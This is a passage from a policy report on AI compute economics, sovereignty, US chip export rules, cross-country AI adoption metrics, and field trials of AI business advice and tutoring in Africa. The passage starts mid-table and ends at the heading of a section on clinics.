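|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.30 | $25.04 | $27.44 |
| 50% | $3.66 | $5.01 | $5.49 |
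| 80% | $2.29 | $3.13 | $3.43 |

Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks GPU rental prices, said in the article allAfrica republished from Rwanda's New Times that renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, against a world average of $7.32. At the world price, owning chips becomes cheaper than renting them once they are busy about 25 percent of the time, or 34 percent if interest is included. At the African price, that happens at about 14 percent, or 18 percent with interest. This favours local data centres more than one might expect after Olkaria.

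Comparing ownership with the average rental price may make owning look better than it is, because a large customer on a long contract would probably pay much less than the average. If that customer paid $3 an hour, an owner would need 61 percent utilisation to match the price without interest and 83 percent with interest, and few new data centres could count on that. The comparison is also inexact because Cassava has not disclosed which GPUs its $720 million would buy, and they may be faster than the H100.

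Rees attributes the high African price to limited supply and expensive energy, but on the figures above, energy can explain only a little of it. Power costs about $0.47 per useful hour at 80 percent utilisation. Tripling that would add less than a dollar, while the African price is $6 above the world average. The more likely cause is scarcity, or idle capacity whose cost is passed on to paying customers. If it is scarcity, more chips should lower the price, which is a reasonable argument for building more capacity.

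The formula also explains the argument over guarantees in Kenya. A site of 2,000 GPUs costs about $32 million a year to own and run. If customers rented the GPUs 10 percent of the time at $7.32 per GPU-hour, the site would earn $12.8 million a year and lose about $19 million. A government that had guaranteed the income would pay the difference every year until the chips wore out.

Most users would buy access to a model and pay for each answer, usually a tiny amount, rather than rent a chip. In the study of teachers in Sierra Leone, an AI reply cost about $0.00005, 98 percent less than loading a web page. At that price, one GPU would have to answer 320 million questions a year to cover its cost, an average of ten every second. The teachers each asked about five questions a month. At that rate, it would take more than 5 million users to cover the cost of one GPU, and Sierra Leone has fewer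 than 10 million people.

Those were short answers from a cheap model. A model that reasons for several minutes, or an agent that works through a long task, uses far more computing and costs more, so fewer users would be enough to cover the costs. A foreign provider has the same costs to cover, but it can keep its chips busy at night by serving customers in other time zones. Where people use AI lightly, buying answers from abroad is much cheaper than owning the chips that produce them.

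### Reasons to pay more for local compute

Governments that want their own compute often cite sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, compute, models and safety. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, so a government could pay somewhat more than the market price to be somewhat less dependent.

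The strongest reason to pay more for domestic computing is often legal. Some African countries require certain data to stay within their borders, so a hospital or tax office there may have to run AI models locally. Governments can change these laws, though, and Manouan and colleagues warn that strict ones deter large cloud companies. Storing data locally also does not fully protect it, because the United States and China can compel their own companies to hand over data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States, concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run the facilities.

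Researchers need compute too. The United Nations Development Programme, working with Zindi, a network of African data scientists, found that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power their projects required. The other 95 percent on Zindi's platform relied on Colab, a Google service that provides older chips free for a few hours a week. Developing a speech model for a neglected language is hard with so little compute, and foreign companies may see little profit in doing it. But these researchers lack access to chips, and chips in another country would serve most of them just as well. Their total need is also modest. A coalition led by the UN programme documented demand for 7 million GPU-hours of training in Africa. Even if all of that demand fell in a single year, it would occupy Cassava's planned 12,000 GPUs for only about 7 percent of the time.

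Compute might also give a country some bargaining power. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a country could deter others from cutting it off by controlling something that AI companies need, such as critical minerals or cheap energy for data centres. It adds that this leverage may work only once, because providers would then find other suppliers. A poor country with one modest data centre has little such leverage. Uganda's hydropower or Kenya's geothermal steam may be more useful in a negotiation than the chips.

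The risk of being cut off is harder to dismiss. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a consultancy's announcement of a discussion paper, says that an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. If so, a local data centre would not have helped anyone who depended on those models, because Anthropic keeps the weights. It would have helped only those who had already downloaded an open-weight model to run there. To protect against a cut-off, a government therefore needs enough chips to run essential services on an open model, which is far fewer than it would need to train competitive models.

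The benefits of domestic computing power have to be weighed against how quickly chips lose value compared with other infrastructure, such as power lines. Senegal's Taouey supercomputer, installed in 2019, has 48 Nvidia V100 chips, and Côte d'Ivoire's machine has 24 K80s, an even older design. Manouan and colleagues rate Taouey at 0.54 petaflops, a measure of speed, and a single Nvidia server from 2024 at 72 to 144. The comparison exaggerates the gap because makers rate AI servers on less precise arithmetic, but some of the techniques that make today's language models affordable won't run on the older chips.

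Data centres also bring few jobs. At the staffing assumed above, the investment comes to $2.4 million per job, and even with four times as many staff it would be $600,000. Construction provides more work, but only for a year or two.

A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would use 876 million kWh, about as much as 6.8 million households would use at the rate of those newly connected in the Kenyan experiment. In Rwanda, which has about 406 megawatts of generating capacity, it would take about a quarter of the total. Cancelling a data centre would not bring electricity to homes like those in Kenya, however, because the cost of a connection kept most of them off the grid. A large and reliable customer can also help finance a new power station, as Manouan and colleagues point out. The conflict over power is worst where factories and towns already suffer blackouts and the data centre has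 first claim on the supply.

### American control over chips abroad

A recent American rule shows how little control a country may gain by hosting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, brought it into force on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round American restrictions. In practice, these are mainly Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

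According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips anywhere in the world needs an American licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. By Nvidia's published figures, an H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a little over a third of a site with 2,000.

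The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a company in Nairobi buys 2,000 H100s for local hospitals and banks, finds too few customers, and decides to rent half of them to a Chinese firm, it may need an American licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator with small sites in several countries could cross the threshold even if no single site does. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

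This also affects the cost of local compute, because turning customers away does the most financial harm to a new data centre with idle chips. In the example without interest, a fall in utilisation from 50 to 25 percent would double a site's cost per chip-hour to $7.32, the same as the world rental price.

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, the rule also requires a licence for the advanced chips themselves, whoever the customers are. It excludes users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo may therefore need a licence that an American company building there does not. Brazil is the only South American country on the Oxford researchers' map of AI compute, and the rule gives American companies an advantage in adding computing capacity there.

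Most African data centres have no obligation under the new rule's remote-access provisions unless they serve many Chinese customers. But policy can change faster than a data centre can recover its costs. In January 2025, the US government published a rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system, with countries sorted into tiers. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce that rule, and the new rule formally removes most of it. Anyone who bought chips with a five-year life in early 2025 has already seen three policies. Renting from an American cloud company is no safer, since the company must follow the same government's rules, but a customer who rents can leave without writing off a building.

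### Between building and renting

Most countries can own some of their computing power and rent the rest. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its foreign dependencies, fixes what it reasonably can and spreads the remaining risk over several suppliers. For compute, that might mean renting most of it and securing a small amount at home or nearby.

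Neighbouring countries could share a cluster. If five countries each built a site of 2,000 GPUs and used it 10 percent of the time, each would pay $18.30 per chip-hour in the example without interest. If they shared one site of that size, they would use it 50 percent of the time and pay $3.66. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for pooled compute as a minimal fallback, enough to let countries leave a foreign provider if they had to. The UN programme's coalition has proposed pooled compute for Africa and estimates the initial investment at $150 million, which would buy about 2,500 GPUs at Cassava's price.

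Politics may be a harder problem than engineering. Members would have to agree on who hosts the cluster and let their data cross a border. The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection took almost ten years to get the 15 ratifications it needed, and came into force only in 2023. Training on public text would be an easier start than inference on medical records, since few data laws would restrict it.

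Instead of building computing capacity, a government can give researchers or start-ups compute vouchers, which are credit they can spend only on computing, with any approved provider. At $7.32 an hour, $1 million would buy about 137,000 chip-hours, or about 137 each for 1,000 researchers. The government pays for no idle time, and because it pays the provider directly, the researchers don't need bank cards. It could also award the vouchers by lottery to test whether a lack of compute was what held people back. However, the money goes abroad, and the country has nothing left when the vouchers run out. Vouchers would also be poor value for a country that could keep its own chips in use most of the time.

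Companies now also sell a middle option between domestic computing power and rented AI services. In October, Cassava Technologies announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* that it would host Nvidia's Nemotron models locally and sell access to them. A customer can keep data in Africa without buying a chip, although both the model and the hardware are Nvidia's. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products can increase a country's control over its infrastructure, data and local versions of models, but often they mainly change the form of its dependence.

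Some uses of AI need no data centre. A small open-weight model can run on a laptop or a good phone, and it keeps working when the network or a foreign supplier fails. The main limit is memory. A model with 4 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs 2 gigabytes for the weights alone, which is too much for many of the cheapest smartphones. Higher memory prices have also made this option more expensive, and small models make more mistakes than large ones. They suit narrow tasks best. Zambian clinics, for example, switched a tuberculosis program to an offline version in which one laptop can serve every patient who comes in.

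## How AI use is spread across countries and what predicts it

The United States leads the world in AI computing power, but twenty economies have a larger share of working-age people who use AI. The American share was 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest estimates. Hosting computing power evidently does not ensure that people use AI, and income predicts use much better, which makes it hard to tell how much infrastructure contributes.

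### How Microsoft and Anthropic measure use

Microsoft calls its measure AI user share, and it estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the formula:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (device score) × (mobile factor)

The researchers calculate the share of Microsoft users who use AI from usage data that owners of Windows computers agree to share with the company. They look for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use a month. Where few owners share their data, the researchers move the country's figure towards the world average. For example, a country with half the average rate of sharing gets a figure halfway between its own and the world's.

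The device score depends on the number of computers and tablets per working-age person. It runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest to 1 in countries near the top. The mobile factor depends on how a country's web traffic divides between phones and computers.

For example, if 25 percent of a country's Windows users use AI and the country's device score is 0.2, the estimate for computers is 5 percent of working-age people. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, the estimate for phones is 7.5 percent. The researchers add the two, subtract an allowance for people who use both (here 0.4 points), and arrive at about 12 percent. More than half of these estimated users are phone users whom Microsoft has not observed.

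This method probably misses a good deal of AI use in poor countries. The Sierra Leonean teachers who asked a chatbot questions in WhatsApp would not have visited any of the 19 services on a computer, and neither would someone who texts ChatGPT through Africell. Where a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead, which lowers the estimate for the countries that depend most on phones. Misra and colleagues also set a minimum device score of 0.1, which raises estimates for the poorest countries that would otherwise have been unrealistically low.

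Many African countries do not have an estimate of their own. Microsoft had too little data for Nigeria, Niger and Sierra Leone, so it gave all three the same West African figure of 8.7 percent. The data for Russia, Iran and parts of China are also limited.

Anthropic's measure is narrower, covering only use of its own chatbot, Claude.ai. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sampled a million conversations and divided each country's share of them by its share of working-age people. A country with 2 percent of working-age people and 0.4 percent of conversations would score 0.2. Nigeria scored 0.2, India 0.27, Indonesia 0.36, Singapore 4.57 and Israel 7.

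Because this index counts conversations, a small group of busy programmers can raise a country's score. It also omits software that businesses have built on Claude, and it covers only one chatbot, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Where another chatbot is popular, the score will be low even if people use AI heavily. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, had 89 percent of the market in China and 43 percent in Russia, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions.

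Both measures show higher AI use in richer countries, but the size of the gap differs. Singapore's Claude score was 23 times Nigeria's, while its AI user share was about 7 times as high. Some of that difference must come from intensity of use, which Microsoft's measure doesn't capture because it counts a person who asks one question in a quarter the same as one who works with a chatbot all day.

Estimates of AI use in the same country can differ more than tenfold. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reports that 97.5 percent of online adults in Kenya said they had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put the country's AI use at 8.7 percent. Microsoft's 2025 paper estimated that 7.8 percent of all working-age people in Kenya used AI, or 21.7 percent of those with internet access. Counting only people with internet access therefore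 explains a factor of nearly three, which leaves a factor of 4.5 between Microsoft's estimate and the survey's. People who answer online surveys are probably keener internet users than most, and the survey may have counted lighter uses of AI. Differences of a few points between countries therefore mean little, but the broad ranking is more reliable because several sources agree on it.

### The gap and the ratio

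Microsoft has published four sets of figures for the Global North and the Global South. The first three appear in its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported that the company released the fourth on 21 September 2026, and a Thai-language report by the news service RYT9 (2026) contains the numbers.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
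|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South grew by more than a quarter, while the ratio barely moved. This is because use grew at nearly the same rate in both, by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. When two numbers grow at the same percentage rate, their ratio stays the same and the difference between them grows at that rate.

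Microsoft usually describes the trend in percentage points. In its first-quarter report, it wrote that adoption was growing "more than twice as fast" in the Global North as in the Global South, because the North had gained 2.8 points and the South 1.3. Relative to each group's starting level, the gains were 11 percent and 9 percent. In the second quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South by this relative measure, at 5.2 percent against 4.7 percent in the North.

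Which countries seem to be doing well also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or in percent. The ten largest percentage-point increases in the second half of 2025 were all in high-income economies. But when Microsoft ranked economies by percentage growth since June 2025, most of the top fifteen were middle-income, including Thailand, Turkey, Laos and Cambodia. None of the fifteen was in Africa. Cambodia's growth of 25 percent added about 1 point to a usage share of 4.6 percent, whereas France grew by 17 percent and added 7 points.

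The percentage-point gap better shows how many people are missing out today. The North now has 126 more AI users per 1,000 working-age people than the South, up from 98. The ratio better shows whether AI use is growing at a slower rate in the South, and so far the difference is small.

Neither number can predict where the two groups will end up. A new technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users are left. A group that starts late will fall further behind in percentage points while the leaders are in the fast phase, even if it later catches up completely. But the figures would look the same at this stage if Southern use were going to settle permanently at a little over half the Northern level. At its recent pace, the South would need 3 to 4.5 years to reach the North's current share, depending on whether its use keeps growing by a constant percentage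 or by a constant number of percentage points.

### Internet access and use among people online

A person who isn't online can't use most AI services, so some of the gap in AI use comes from a gap in internet use. In the first-quarter figures, 90.1 percent of people in the North were online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives the share of online people who use AI, which is 30.5 percent in the North and 23.4 percent in the South. The North therefore leads by a factor of 1.37 in internet use and 1.30 in AI use among people online, which multiply to give the overall ratio of 1.79.

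If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and its internet users used AI at their present rate, AI use there would be 21.1 percent. That would reduce the gap with the North from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4, or by slightly less than half.

Microsoft also published figures for electricity and digital skills, which allow a division into more steps. Each row in the table below gives the share of people who pass one step among those who passed the previous one. The last column shows the percentage of the overall ratio that each step accounts for, calculated with logarithms because the ratios multiply.

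| Step | North | South | Ratio | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 | 17% |
| Is online, among people with electricity | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 | 37% |
| Has digital skills, among people online | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 | 10% |
| Uses AI, among people with digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 | 35% |

About a third of the difference in AI use remains after accounting for electricity, internet use and digital skills. The calculation assumes that everyone who uses AI has digital skills, everyone with digital skills is online, and everyone online has electricity. This is roughly true for a chatbot on a screen but not for a voice service on a basic phone. The skills figure is probably the least reliable, since skills are harder to measure than power connections.

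Most people who are offline already live within range of a mobile signal, so the internet row does not show the effect of missing networks. New masts would change only a small part of that 37 percent.

Misra and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about access. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among the 111 that had their own estimates, an average of 9 percent of working-age people used AI, against 17 percent in the wider set. Among people with internet access, however, the average was 23 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. In Zambia, 12 percent of working-age people used AI, but 34 percent of those online did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10 and 33 percent. The researchers concluded that access was the main barrier in these countries, since people who already had it were keen to use AI.

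This doesn't contradict the calculation for North and South, because the other 96 countries are not all rich. In Morocco and Kazakhstan, for example, only 12 and 14 percent of people online used AI. But one reason to doubt that access is the main barrier is that the first people to get online in a poor country tend to be its richest and best educated, so we would expect them to use AI more than the average person online elsewhere.

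The other reason is the minimum device score. Suppose only 3 percent of people in a country have a computer, the formula treats this as 10 percent, and a quarter of Windows users there use AI. If phones carry twice as much traffic as computers, the formula gives an AI user share of 7.4 percent, compared with 2.2 percent without the minimum. If 30 percent of people are online, that amounts to 25 percent of online people with the minimum and 7 percent without it. The minimum may well be a sensible correction, since many people in such countries have only a phone. But it could also be part of the reason AI use appears so high among online users in the least-connected countries.

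Mixing regional and national figures causes a similar problem. Misra and colleagues left countries with mixed figures out of this comparison, but their full table implies that 55 percent of internet users in Burundi use AI, more than in Norway, because it divides an East African average for AI use by Burundi's own very low internet use.

### Income, office work and exposure to AI

AI use rises steadily with income. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI user share and income per head (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The device score used to adjust user share creates some of this correlation, because richer countries have more computers. Claude use is not adjusted this way and follows income just as closely, so most of the pattern is probably real.

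Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, asked whether the kind of work people do explains the pattern better. They took the International Labour Organization's scores for how much of each occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and calculated each country's exposure as the average score, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. For example, if farmers scored 0.12 and office workers 0.45, a country where 80 percent of people farm and the rest work in offices would have an exposure of 0.19, and one where 30 percent farm would have 0.35. Across the 141 countries they covered, actual exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

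Exposure predicted the use of all three companies' products. In countries where exposure was 0.10 higher, Claude use per person was 12 times as high and Microsoft's AI user share was about 20 points higher. OpenAI publishes only rankings for ChatGPT. On average, the fifth of countries with the highest exposure ranked above 86 percent of countries in ChatGPT use, and the fifth with the lowest exposure ranked above 15 percent.

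But exposure did not improve predictions once Murugan and colleagues accounted for a country's income and its share of white-collar workers, such as managers, professionals and clerks. For Claude, they could compare the statistical models using R², the share of the variation between countries that a model explains.

| What the model of Claude use includes | R² |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.77 |
| White-collar share | 0.79 |
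| Income per head | 0.84 |
| White-collar share and income | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.86 |

Countries with twice the income had about 2.1 times as much Claude use per person, or about 1.6 times as much among countries with the same white-collar share. This suggests that income matters beyond the office jobs that come with it. However, the model doesn't include internet use, electricity or schooling, so its income estimate also reflects these and other differences between richer and poorer countries.

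Data from 114 countries are not enough to separate the effect of exposure on Claude use from the effects of white-collar share and income, because those two together account for 93 percent of the variation in exposure. In the model with all three predictors, the estimated effect of a 0.10 rise in exposure is close to zero, but the uncertainty ranges from a 60 percent fall in use to two and a half times as much use.

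AI use does not always rise with income. In Microsoft's 2025 estimates, 25 percent of working-age people in Jordan used AI, compared with only 17 percent in Japan, where income per head is more than seven times as high. The Gambia had a larger share of users than Kenya, with less than half the income per head. Among high-income countries, use levelled off at between 25 and 45 percent, though Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were far above that range.

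### Language

AI models are less useful to people whose language they handle badly, so better language support should raise use. South Korea is the main example. The early OpenAI model GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100. OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all users in April 2025 and released GPT-5 that August. South Korea's AI user share rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. The country already had excellent internet access, so new infrastructure probably doesn't explain the rise.

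A craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli also brought millions of Koreans to ChatGPT in the month GPT-4o arrived. During the same period, the government set up a national AI committee and passed an AI law. Microsoft lists all of these as causes but does not estimate how much each contributed.

In Japan, the share rose from 16.7 to 24.7 percent over the same period. The gap between English and Japanese scores on a standard test of general knowledge had shrunk from 20 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 points with GPT-4o. However, that improvement came in 2024, before most of the growth, and Japan may have been catching up with other countries of similar income.

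Microsoft's broader argument about language relies on a benchmark that covers 14 languages. Of the seven economies where use grew fastest, only South Korea and Japan mainly use one of those languages. The others are Thailand, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey. Models may have improved in Thai and Lao as well, but the benchmark doesn't cover them. A more convincing study would compare countries by how much each new model improved in their language, since a release reaches most countries on the same day but improves performance in some languages far more than in others.

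The Korean experience may also not carry over to the languages of most concern in poor countries. Many African languages lack the vast written literature that models can learn from in Korean. If improving models' Wolof or Bemba did raise use as much, language research might be cheap compared with building networks, but nobody has measured this across countries.

### What people use AI for

Countries also differ in what people use AI for. Appel and colleagues found that programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In countries with more use per person, a larger share went to education, science and business. This is probably because programmers are among the first to adopt tools like Claude, and other people follow. The pattern might be weaker for another chatbot, since Claude is popular with programmers.

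Appel and colleagues also compared how people work with the model. They distinguish automation, where the user hands over a complete task and takes the result, from augmentation, where the user asks for explanations, checks work or improves a draft over several rounds. People in countries with low use were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the kinds of task.

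It is unclear what it means that users in countries with low AI use delegate more. Delegating a task may help a small firm that could not afford a specialist. It may also mean that users learn less, or that they have fewer free messages and want to finish quickly. Worldwide, the share of conversations in which users delegated a task with little further discussion rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months, so countries with low use may be ahead of a general trend. These figures do not measure whether anyone earned or learned more from the conversations.

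### Why these patterns don't show what infrastructure would do

Rich countries have better grids, more internet users, more offices, better schools and more AI use. A correlation between any two of these could arise because income, or something that raises income, causes both. Statistical controls only partly solve the problem. If a regression leaves out income, the estimated effect of infrastructure also includes the effects of other advantages that rich countries have. If it includes income, the estimate leaves out any benefit that infrastructure brings by making a country richer, which is one of the main reasons to build it.

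The correlations also describe people who are already online, while a new network would bring in people who are not. The figures imply that about 35 percent of people in Zambia are online. If everybody else came online and used AI at the same rate, the country's AI user share would rise from 12 to 34 percent. If only one in twenty of the newcomers used AI, the share would reach 15 percent. The Kenyan electricity experiment is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, since the households that would connect only when the price was close to zero gained least from a connection. Misra and colleagues accept that new users may differ from early ones, and they recommend spending on digital literacy and cheaper internet as well as on networks.

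AI use can also change quickly while infrastructure stays almost the same. After DeepSeek released its free chatbot in January 2025, China's AI user share rose from 8 to 20 percent within months, according to Misra and colleagues. Microsoft has limited data from China, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but China's grid and internet could not have changed much in that time. The country seems to have lacked a good free product that was easy to obtain.

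A better test of infrastructure's effect on AI use would compare use in the same places before and after a new cable or mast arrives, as the studies of internet access did for jobs and household spending. Misra and colleagues say their method could produce weekly estimates wherever there are enough data, which would help. But their data come from Windows computers, and most people who get online through a new rural mast would have only a phone.

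## Field trials of AI services in low-income settings

Randomised trials can show whether AI helps the people who use it, which comparisons of AI use between countries can't. Researchers have run such trials with small businesses, schools and clinics in Africa, and India's government has sent AI weather forecasts to tens of millions of farmers. Pupils have gained the most so far. Researchers have detected little benefit for patients, and some business owners lost money.

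### What a trial can show about complements

Most of these trials change only access to the AI, and both groups keep whatever teachers, cash or medicines they already had. Such a trial measures what AI adds in that setting, but not how much of the gain depends on the setting. To test whether AI and a supervising teacher, for example, are complements, researchers need four groups: AI alone, a teacher alone, both, and neither. Then:

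Complementarity = (gain from both − gain from the teacher alone) − gain from AI alone

Each gain is relative to the group with neither. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI alone raises test scores by 0.05 of a standard deviation, a teacher-led study session alone by 0.10, and the two together by 0.30. AI then adds 0.20 where there is a teacher and 0.05 where there is none, so the complementarity is the difference, 0.15. If the two together raised scores by only 0.12, the complementarity would be −0.03. AI would then be substituting for much of the teacher's work, and schools without teachers would gain more from it.

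None of the African trials below has all four groups, so they offer indirect evidence, such as whether people who started with more schooling or a better business gained more.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, whom the researchers began recruiting through Facebook advertisements in 2023. About half, chosen at random, received a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4. Its standing instructions described Kenyan small firms so that it would suggest, for instance, borrowing from a local savings group rather than a venture capital fund. It answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received written business guides, which people seldom read. None of the owners were among Kenya's poorest people. The typical owner was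 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

Over the next two months, access to the assistant raised an index of revenue and profit by 0.05 of a standard deviation on average, and the true effect probably lies between a loss of 0.06 and a gain of 0.16. In a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, owners whose businesses were doing better than the median at the start gained about 15 percent, and the rest lost about 8 percent. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and is more cautious about the gain, which is less certain than the loss.

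The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A program that Otis and colleagues trained to predict an owner's group from their messages did no better than chance. Owners received about 24 suggestions on average, and the two groups acted on different ones. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the assistant reported cutting prices or advertising, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. A price cut that brings in no new customers lowers revenue. Stronger owners more often reported changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

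The missing complement here seems to have been judgement, but the trial did not randomly assign judgement, and stronger owners may also have had more cash to act on a good idea. The explanation comes from reading the owners' messages and survey answers afterwards, so it is less secure than the finding that stronger and weaker owners had different results. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models. A current model might ask about a shop's margins before suggesting a discount, and so make some of the choices for the owner. Repeating the trial with a current model would show whether that is enough to reverse the losses.

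### Tutoring with a teacher in the room

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank trial of after-school English sessions in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 attended twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, working in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers, who had three days of training, opened each session with a prepared prompt and kept pupils on task, but did not teach. The prompts told the chatbot to act as a tutor and to avoid simply giving answers.

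Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than applicants who lost. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. Interventions tested in randomised trials in schools in low- and middle-income countries typically raise test scores by about 0.10 standard deviations, so these are large effects for six weeks.

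There are two reasons for caution. First, only 64 percent of the lottery's winners and 50 percent of its losers sat the final test, a gap that can bias the comparison in either direction. De Simone and colleagues calculated how large the bias could be and found that the effect stayed positive even after allowing for it. The World Bank's repository for reproducible research confirms that the paper's figures follow from its data and code, but that doesn't show what the missing pupils would have scored. Second, one school supplied a third of the pupils in the programme. Without it, the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

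Students who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot, the teachers and up to 18 more hours of English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra hours explain much of the effect, since human tutoring in large groups usually achieves little.

A later trial in Sierra Leone removes most of this doubt. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which was run with Fab AI and enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. In half of the classes, pupils used Gemini in pairs, on tablets or computers, for about half of their normal mathematics lessons over eight weeks. The other classes had the same number of lessons without it, and all the teachers had the same one-day training. Classes with Gemini ended 0.26 of a standard deviation ahead, although the true figure could be anything from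 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and administered the pupils' tests.

The gains per hour in the two countries are close. The Nigerian pupils attended about 13 hours on average and gained roughly 0.018 of a standard deviation per hour. Google estimates 0.016 per hour. The subjects and tests differ, so some of this agreement must be luck.

An older trial supports the same conclusion. In 2023, some of 637 children in Ghana were given access to Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies* reports that children with access improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, compared with 2.12 points for the others, though a quarter of the children had dropped out by then. The trial used weaker technology than the Sierra Leonean one, and the children needed only a phone for an hour a week and a study hall.

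In the largest trial, Ma, Feng and colleagues assigned 8,647 pupils in 315 primary classes in rural China to software that used AI to tailor lessons to each child, to similar software without tailoring, or to other educational activities. The AI version did not significantly raise achievement. This was a harder test than the Nigerian trial because every group had something useful to do. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that many studies compare AI with an active alternative, so a null result means only that AI was no better than that alternative.

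In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who were already doing well gained more. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 larger for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting mathematics score. If the average pupil gained 0.26, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 and a pupil one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. Teachers there mentioned gaps in reading and digital skills. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes gained more, and many of the poorer pupils had rarely or never used a computer before. Reading is probably the skill pupils most need to benefit from a text-based tutor, and the weakest pupils lack it.

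Supervision seems to matter because a chatbot can also do pupils' work for them. In an earlier Turkish study that De Simone and colleagues cite, pupils who relied too heavily on a chatbot learned less, and prompts that made it act like a tutor gave better results. Contractor and Reyes let American undergraduates use ordinary ChatGPT in a timed assignment. Students who used it to explain things kept a gain a week later, while those who had it write their essays did not. In Sierra Leone, only 5 percent of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers, perhaps because a teacher set the task and walked round the room.

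### Decision support in Nairobi clinics

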